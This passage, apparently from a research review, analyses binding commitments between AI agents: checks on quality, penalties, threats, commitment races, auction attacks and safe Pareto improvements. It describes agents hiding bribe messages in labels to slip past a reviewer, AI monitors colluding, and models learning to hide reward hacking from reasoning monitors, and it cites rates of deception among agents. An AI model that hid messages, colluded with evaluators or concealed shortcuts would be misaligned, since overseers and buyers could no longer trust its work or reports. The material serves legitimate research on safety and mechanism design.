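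An agent can deliver poor work without faking any evidence if the contract doesn't measure quality. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses a hired agent that chooses both which model to use and how many tokens to spend, while the principal sees neither choice. The paper derives a payment rule that gives the agent reason to choose well, and in simulations, principals and agents moved towards the predicted behaviour. But the simulations used benchmark questions with known answers, which much commissioned work lacks, and the main model assumes that checking answers is free.

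Even a good test can leave some aspects of quality unchecked. If 10 of the 1,000 records describe medical emergencies, a random set of 20 test records has an 82% chance of including no emergencies. A seller could neglect emergencies and usually pass. At average costs this would save the seller only 0.04, so it has little reason to do it, but the harm to the buyer could be serious. The buyer can respond by choosing test records according to how much harm an error could do, instead of purely at random.

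### Hidden messages and new identities

Two agents can also evade a check together. The buyer might hire a second agent to review the labels, and the seller might try to bribe it. If the contract forbids them to communicate, the seller can hide a message in the labels. When a borderline record has two acceptable labels, the seller's choice between them can carry one bit. With 50 such records, the seller can send about 15 digits, enough for an amount and an account number, without mislabeling any. The reviewer has to know the code, so this works best if both agents have the same owner or expect to use the same scheme. The buyer can mostly prevent this with a fixed rule for labeling borderline records.

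Steganography is the hiding of a message in ordinary-looking content. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani and colleagues, 2024) found that the models of the time were generally poor at it, though GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski and colleagues, 2025) found that newer models still couldn't normally get short messages past a monitor, but sometimes could if they had an unmonitored place to work and could agree on a code.

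More recent events suggest that agents may not need a sophisticated code. Duclaux and colleagues cite 2026 reports of agents that worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to get information for others, although this seemed to go against their individual interests. Sellers could cooperate much more simply by comparing the batches they receive from the same buyer, since any record that appears in several batches is probably a test record.

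Finally, if a seller is caught and its only penalty is a bad reputation, its owner can shut it down and start again under a new name. The registry that Xiong and colleagues studied offers little protection, since faking a reputation there costs almost nothing.

Buyers can respond by paying newcomers less. Suppose every seller has an 80% chance of finding another job after each one, so it expects five jobs in total, and buyers always discover carelessness after paying. A careful seller earns 4 − *D* on its first job, where *D* is the newcomer discount, and 4 on each later job. A careless seller that changes its name every time earns 8 − *D* on every job. Over five jobs, the careful seller earns 20 − *D* and the careless one earns 40 − 5*D*, so careful work pays at least as well once *D* reaches 5.

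At that discount, a careful newcomer gets 5 for work that costs it 6, so it loses money on its first job. Honest newcomers pay for the dishonest ones. A bond burdens them less because they get it back, but they need to have the money up front.

### Penalising the mention of a shortcut

An accidental experiment at Google shows what can happen when a model is penalised for what it writes about its conduct. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report Google published in October. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and could penalise it. The concern was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly.

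During the run, the frequency of words related to such shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

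If those features track the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. By that rough estimate, the displacement rate was well above 1. But the penalty may not have caused the whole increase, because shortcuts may become more common during training anyway, and the quoted passage doesn't give their number in the comparison run.

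*Optimizing the Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes a similar effect when only a model's final output was penalised. Early in training, the model openly mentioned in its reasoning that it had read the code that would check its answer. Later, it reasoned through the problem without mentioning the code. The note suggests that this happens partly because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output.

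These results are only an analogy for commitments, because the models had promised nothing and no other agent relied on their words. Training also changes a model's weights, whereas a bond changes the payoffs of an agent whose weights usually stay the same. Most importantly, Google's run penalised the model for writing about a shortcut. A bond that the seller loses for wrong labels penalises the conduct itself, so the seller can't avoid the penalty by keeping quiet.

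A contract that fines a seller whenever the seller's own log records a shortcut gives the seller a reason to stop recording shortcuts. The buyer would then lose its best source of information. A contract that relies on a seller's honest reports should penalise missing or false entries more heavily than the problems the seller reports.

### Indirect evidence for the rival claim

*DecepEval* (2026) compares deception by AI agents across 28 scenarios in ten fields, first under neutral conditions and then with inducements to deceive. With inducements, agents deceived in 37.2% of software engineering cases, the lowest rate of any field. The rate was 74.3% in medicine and life sciences, 72.8% in law and public governance, and 72.7% in finance and management. *DecepEval* suggests that the rate is lower in software because specifications are explicit and anyone can run the tests, whereas checking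 a medical or legal task may mean reconstructing many steps.

This fits the rival claim, but the fields differ in many other ways, including how models are trained for them. Inducements still raised the rate in software by 27.5 percentage points. The comparison also doesn't show what adding a check to the same task would do, or whether the software agents deceived people about things their tests don't cover.

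The tile game of Wyse and colleagues comes closer to a direct test. When agents had an enforced contract for some tiles, they made fewer unenforced promises about others. This again favours the rival claim, because agents had fewer promises to break. However, agents that make fewer promises aren't necessarily more honest, and the game gave them few ways to cheat on quality or evidence.

Agents can also switch between kinds of lie. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) put agents in a game where they announced their next moves and could attack one another. They broke 44% of their announcements without permission to lie and 65% with it. Most of the increase came from naming one target and attacking another, which rose from 17% to 34%. A check that covered only promises of peace would have missed those lies.

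### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that gives agents both a checked and an unchecked way to deceive and varies only whether the check is present. ContractSim, the catering test from Sajja and colleagues, would be a good starting point. Its supplier already has private information and several weeks in which to cheat, and the researchers have 180 contracts with known chances of success.

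The test would need two additions. The supplier would choose between fresh and old ingredients, which affect how much the food is worth to the customer but not how many dishes arrive. It would also send the customer a weekly message about its stock and costs. The experiment could then compare five arms:

| Arm | Number of dishes | Freshness | What the arm would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | Promise only | Promise only | How much suppliers deceive without any check |
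| Quantity check | Checked, with a bond | Promise only | Whether deception moves to freshness |
| Freshness check | Promise only | Checked, with a bond | Whether deception moves to quantity |
| Both checks | Checked, with a bond | Checked, with a bond | Whether deception moves to the messages |
| Record only | Logged, with no penalty | Promise only | Whether being recorded matters without a penalty |

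Each supplier model would play the same contracts in every arm, with the same prices and bad luck. The customer would be a fixed program that responds to the supplier's messages, for example by paying early when the supplier reports a shortage, so a false message can do harm. An honest supplier should earn the same in each arm, since otherwise the check would also change how much it can afford to spend on food.

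The main measure would be the customer's loss compared with a game against an honest supplier, broken down into losses from missing dishes, stale food and false messages. The displacement rate can be calculated from these figures. The researchers should also report the supplier's gain, the cost of the check and any penalties wrongly charged to honest suppliers.

They could distinguish lies from errors by checking whether the supplier knew the truth when it sent each message, as *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does for customer-service agents. They could also record the supplier's private plan before each message and action, as Shi and colleagues did in *When Agents Lie*. Asking the supplier afterwards would be less useful, because a later report doesn't establish what an agent had committed to earlier, as *From Deceptive Outputs to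 Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns. The same paper warns that a false output alone doesn't show that an agent prefers falsehood. The customer's loss is the same whatever the supplier intended, so they can measure the displacement rate without knowing the supplier's intent.

Testing for deception in the talk before signing would need a separate version of the experiment that includes negotiation. *The Point of No Return* (2026) has suitable scenarios, including car sales in which the seller can conceal information and job negotiations in which a candidate can invent a better offer. Its prompts contain no instruction to deceive. Another version of the experiment could let suppliers return under a new name after losing a bond.

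Researchers would need about 290 independent games in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in stale deliveries from 20% of games to 30%. Sajja and colleagues ran 4,860 games in their study, so an experiment of this size should be feasible. Allowing enough time is harder, because agents may need many attempts to discover a new route, and owners may need months to build agents that exploit it. If the suppliers play only once, a low displacement rate might mean only that they haven't found the other routes yet. The researchers should therefore also train some suppliers to seek profit under each check, then measure the rate again.

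## Commitments that do harm: threats, races and collusion

An agent can bind itself to do harm as firmly as to do a job. Suppose a buyer agent and a seller agent share a gain of 4 if they agree on a price, and each can yield or insist on the larger share.

| | Seller yields | Seller insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Buyer insists** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken. Each agent does best by insisting if the other yields and yielding if the other insists. In one equilibrium the buyer gets 3, and in another the seller does. In a third, each insists half the time, so a quarter of deals fail and each agent averages 1.5.

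If the seller runs a program that can only insist, and shows it to the buyer before the buyer chooses, the buyer gets 1 by yielding and 0 by insisting. The buyer therefore yields, and the seller gets 3. If both agents bind themselves to insist without seeing what the other has done, both get 0.

### Threats that carry themselves out

Carrying out a threat usually harms the agent that made it, so others can often ignore the threat. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a game in which one player has a coin and the other can trigger nuclear annihilation. The first player keeps the coin, because annihilation would destroy the second player too. But if the second player can first bind itself to trigger annihilation automatically unless it gets the coin, the first player hands it over.

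A seller that holds the only copy of the buyer's records could similarly use a program that deletes them unless the buyer pays 5 more. Deleting the records gains the seller nothing, so if the seller could still change its mind, the buyer might refuse to pay and expect it to back down. But with the program in place, the buyer loses the records if it refuses. If the buyer pays, nobody has broken a commitment, and the log shows only an extra payment.

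The threat can work even if the buyer isn't sure it is binding. In Chicken, suppose the buyer thinks the seller's commitment is binding with probability *c*, and that the seller will yield if it isn't. The buyer's expected payoff is 2 − *c* from yielding and 3 − 3*c* from insisting, so it yields once *c* exceeds one half. Attestation and proofs of inference can raise *c* for threats as well as promises. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* therefore warns that transparency might make aggressive commitments more attractive.

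Agents can also threaten to punish each other for making commitments. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine a British prime minister who wants to order submarines to retaliate if Britain is attacked. Spies report that an enemy has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the prime minister gives that order. Because the enemy committed first, the prime minister's order would now cause the kind of attack it was meant to deter.

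### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this advantage can push agents into committing too soon, sometimes with disastrous results. The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care whether its options are poor because somebody threatened it, so it takes the best one left. Others can therefore gain by committing before it does.

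With the payoffs above, a race to commit can leave both agents worse off. Suppose each agent decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to bind itself to insist. If only one does, the other yields. If neither does, they play the ordinary game and average 1.5. An agent that expects the other to commit with probability *r* earns 3(1 − *r*) by committing and *r* + 1.5(1 − *r*) by waiting, so it gains by committing if *r* is below 0.6. In equilibrium, each agent commits 60% of the time and averages 1.2, compared with 1.5 if neither could commit, and the share of deals that fail rises from 25% to 40%.

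An agent could try to make aggressive demands unprofitable by binding itself to refuse them at least one time in three. A rival that insists would then average a payoff of at most 2, which it could also get by sharing equally. But the agent has to make this policy known before the rival commits, so the two are still racing to commit first. Two agents with different ideas of a fair share would also sometimes refuse each other's offers and lose the deal.

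Another reply is that an agent can avoid pressure by ignoring what its rival has done until it has made its own commitment. The rival then gains nothing by going first. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* relied on this idea, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now suggests only that the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into disaster.

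*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes bargaining in two phases. In the first, each agent can limit which bargaining programs it may later use, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. This phase ends when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. In the second, the programs exchange demands and state what they will do if talks fail. They either agree or lock in incompatible demands.

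The programs can be conditional. For example, one program might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. The model also explains why an agent might choose ignorance. If it wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will, it might close its channels in the meantime so that its rival gains nothing by making an early demand. This is risky because the rival may be doing the same.

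The model assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information. It also leaves out the choices of the agents' developers and any concern for reputation, since it includes only two agents. DiGiovanni expects that relaxing the first two assumptions would not change which remedies look most promising, but this is open to doubt because agents today can seldom prove how they will act. The model does not, however, assume that agents reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other, so it can represent two agents that each wrongly expect the other to yield.

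### Committing ahead of an auction or exchange

Smart contracts already let a player commit first. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) treats the choice of a contract as a move in the game. With a single contract, one player commits and the others respond, which economists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. With two, the first player's contract can also depend on which contract the second player chooses.

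*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) shows how such contracts can be used to attack an auction. Suppose a seller has two identical items, and buyers A, B and C each want one and value it at 6, 10 and 14 respectively. Normally, B and C each bid just over 6 to outbid A.

Buyer C could instead publish a contract that bids two cents if A and B commit to bidding one cent each, and just over 6 if they don't. If both comply, C gets an item for almost nothing, and A and B have equal chances of getting the other. B then expects a gain of 5, compared with 4 in the normal auction, so it complies. A also complies, because it would otherwise get nothing.

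Buyer A could make the same offer, backed by a threat to bid just over 10. Carrying out the threat would cost A more than the item is worth to it, but B and C do better by complying.

| Expected gain | Normal auction | C commits first | A commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Buyer B | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Buyer C | 8 | 14 | 7 |
| Seller's revenue | 12 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Total | 24 | 22 | 18 |

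The seller loses nearly everything, and the total value from the sale falls because items may go to buyers who value them less. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the attack almost always works in large auctions if valuations are spread evenly over a range and there are at most about 53% more buyers than items. The attack also applies to the auctions that decide which transactions enter the next block on Ethereum. The result is theoretical and assumes that buyers know one another's valuations and can read and respond to one another's contracts. Software agents could read and respond to contracts more easily than people can. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) shows that commitments can also create new equilibria in a market where several vendors compete for one buyer.

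An exchange between two agents can be vulnerable too. In the escrow for digital files described earlier, the price was 10 and each side deposited 2. If the file is worth 15 to the buyer, the buyer would normally gain 5. But the seller can first bind itself to send the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. The buyer complies because it would gain 0 by refusing, but still gains 3 if it receives the file and loses its deposit.

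The seller earns no more than in an honest sale, so only a spiteful seller would do this. Still, the proof that honesty is this escrow's only equilibrium didn't allow for commitments made before the game. Landis and Schwartzbach show that Schwartzbach's escrow with an arbiter resists the attack. Its arbiter sometimes rules for the wrong side, so a seller that provokes a false dispute risks losing it. Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that checking games in general for such weaknesses can take an impractical amount of computation.

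### When reading the other agent makes things worse

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do. Simulation often helps, as in an example where Alice is considering whether to entrust $100,000 to a company's AI, which might steal it. Without simulation, she keeps her money in the bank. If she can pay $7,000 to run the AI first, there is an equilibrium in which the AI is honest 93% of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

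But simulation can also expose something a player needs to keep secret. In another example, two partners can each earn 100 from a joint project. The second partner keeps the profits in an account protected by a password, which the first can try to guess. A wrong guess leads to jail, so the first partner doesn't try. If the first partner can easily simulate the second choosing the password, it will learn the password and steal the money. The second partner foresees this and refuses the project, so both get nothing.

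Simulation can also hurt the player that uses it. In Chicken, if the seller knows that the buyer will always simulate it before choosing, the seller can insist. The buyer will see this and yield, so the seller gets 3, just as it would by committing first.

These results assume that the simulation predicts everything perfectly, including the outcome of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) finds that if simulation reveals only the odds of each action in a simple trust game, it no longer produces an equilibrium that is better for both players. This matters for language models, which normally choose their words partly at random.

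### Trust between agents, at someone else's expense

In the auction, smart contracts helped the buyers cooperate against the seller. Sellers can also use them against a buyer. Suppose two sellers compete for two labelling jobs that each cost 6 to do. If both charge 10, each gets one job and earns 4. If both charge 12, each earns 6. But if one charges 10 and the other charges 12, the cheaper seller gets both jobs and earns 8. This Prisoner's Dilemma protects the buyer by keeping prices down.

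A contract that makes a lone undercutter pay the other seller 5 removes this protection. If the rival charges 12, undercutting now earns 3, less than the 6 from also charging 12. If the rival undercuts, charging 12 earns the payment of 5, more than the 4 from matching the lower price. Both sellers therefore charge 12, and the buyer pays 24 for the two jobs instead of 20. The contract works the same way as the one that produced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma earlier.

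Models may already be able to write such contracts. In Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game, models nearly always proposed payments large enough to remove the temptation to free-ride. They weren't trying to fix prices, but the task is similar. Models would need a separate skill to keep such a contract secret.

Agents can also collude against their own principals. A seller that wants to bribe an evaluator risks the evaluator taking the money and still rejecting the work. A smart contract can remove the need for either side to trust the other by holding the bribe and releasing it when the evaluator's approval appears on the blockchain.

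Duclaux and colleagues worry about collusion in AI safety methods where one model checks or debates another. If each model would gain by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means colluding. Duclaux and colleagues found that transparency makes cooperation easier, so it could also make this collusion easier, and they suggest that designers control how much agents can learn about one another. Their evidence comes from small programs, and the 2026 incidents they cite don't show how much binding commitments would add to the risk of collusion. Hiding information would also make it harder for honest agents to verify each other's promises.

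### Making a clash less costly

The buyer and seller in Chicken could avoid a failed deal by agreeing beforehand to take 2 each, but an agent that expects to win 3 would refuse. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes that leave nobody worse off, no matter how the agents would have played.

In the paper's main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both send the military to make the demand, there is a war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only unarmed leaders, but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash no longer kills anyone. Each country's instruction applies only if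 the other gives the same one.

The same method works for the buyer and seller. Their principals can agree that if both agents insist, the deal will go through at a middle price, giving each principal 2. The agents still score 0 in that case, so they have the same reasons to yield as before. If each agent insists half the time, the principals' average rises from 1.5 to 2, and neither principal is worse off in any of the four outcomes.

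However, the agents must actually act on their scores. If the seller's principal secretly tells its agent that the middle price is fine, the agent can insist every time and get either 2 or 3. Each side therefore needs to verify the other's instructions, which is difficult for the reasons given earlier. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores a weaker requirement, in which the other side can check commitments only afterwards.

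Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose a way to keep the agents' incentives real. Applied to the buyer and seller, it works like this:

1. The principals commit to completing the deal whatever their agents choose.
2. They sell an outsider a contract that pays 4 if both agents insist and nothing otherwise.
3. If both insist, the whole gain of 4 goes to the outsider, so the principals still get 0 from the deal.

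An outsider who expects a clash a quarter of the time would pay up to 1 for the contract. If the principals split that payment, each gains 0.5, which again raises their average from 1.5 to 2. But the outsider profits from a clash, so it must have no way to influence the agents. The principals must also keep the sale price hidden until the game is over, because it reveals how likely the outsider thinks a clash is.

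There are often several possible improvements, and the two sides may disagree about which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments between players made safe improvements considerably more common, but also tended to make it harder to agree on one.

### Renegotiation clauses and conditional disclosure

Agents that can read each other's programs could add a renegotiation clause to their own. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two assistants scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. With a renegotiation clause,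 each program first works out what would happen without the clause. If the assistants would insist on different slots and both have a clause that leads to the third slot, they take that slot.

An agent loses nothing by adding the clause if its partner treats the agent the same as before. Under this and some other assumptions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents have no reason to reject a more flexible form of renegotiation, which guarantees each of them at least its worst payoff among the efficient outcomes. An outcome is efficient if no other would help one side without hurting the other. In both the scheduling game and Chicken, this guaranteed minimum is 1.

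This is better than 0, but it could encourage aggression. If both agents in Chicken know that a clash will give them 1 each, insisting is never worse than yielding and sometimes better. Both might then insist every time and get 1, less than the 1.5 they averaged without the clause. Safe Pareto improvements avoid this problem if they keep the agents' incentives the same.

Agents may also clash because one doesn't know how strong the other is. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that offers to divide a disputed territory without knowing whether its rival has a strong army. The rival could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. A strong rival therefore keeps them out, receives too small an offer, and goes to war.

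Conditional disclosure would let the rival reveal its strength only to a program that has committed not to exploit the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a version of the folk theorem for such programs, so the two countries can avoid war in equilibrium. A seller could also reveal its true costs only to a buyer program bound not to use them to force down the price. But as with other program equilibria, the two sides still have to settle on one outcome. They also need a way to verify that the information is true and that the other program will keep its commitment.

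### Limits on what agents can enforce

Courts generally refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements and contracts signed under duress. A smart contract pays out without a court's involvement, so any similar limit has to come from the platform that runs it or from penalties on the agents' principals.

A platform could slow the race to commit by holding each new commitment for a day and cancelling any that clash. In Chicken, both agents would still commit to insisting, but the platform would cancel both commitments. They would then play the ordinary game and average 1.5 instead of 1.2. The rule works only if the platform can recognise a clash, which may be hard when each program's behaviour depends on the other's. An agent might also evade the rule by committing on another platform.

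Banning harmful terms is harder because a contract that fines a seller for undercutting the others looks the same in code as one that fines a partner for defecting. To tell them apart, a platform would need to know that the action is a price cut and that a buyer outside the contract benefits from it.
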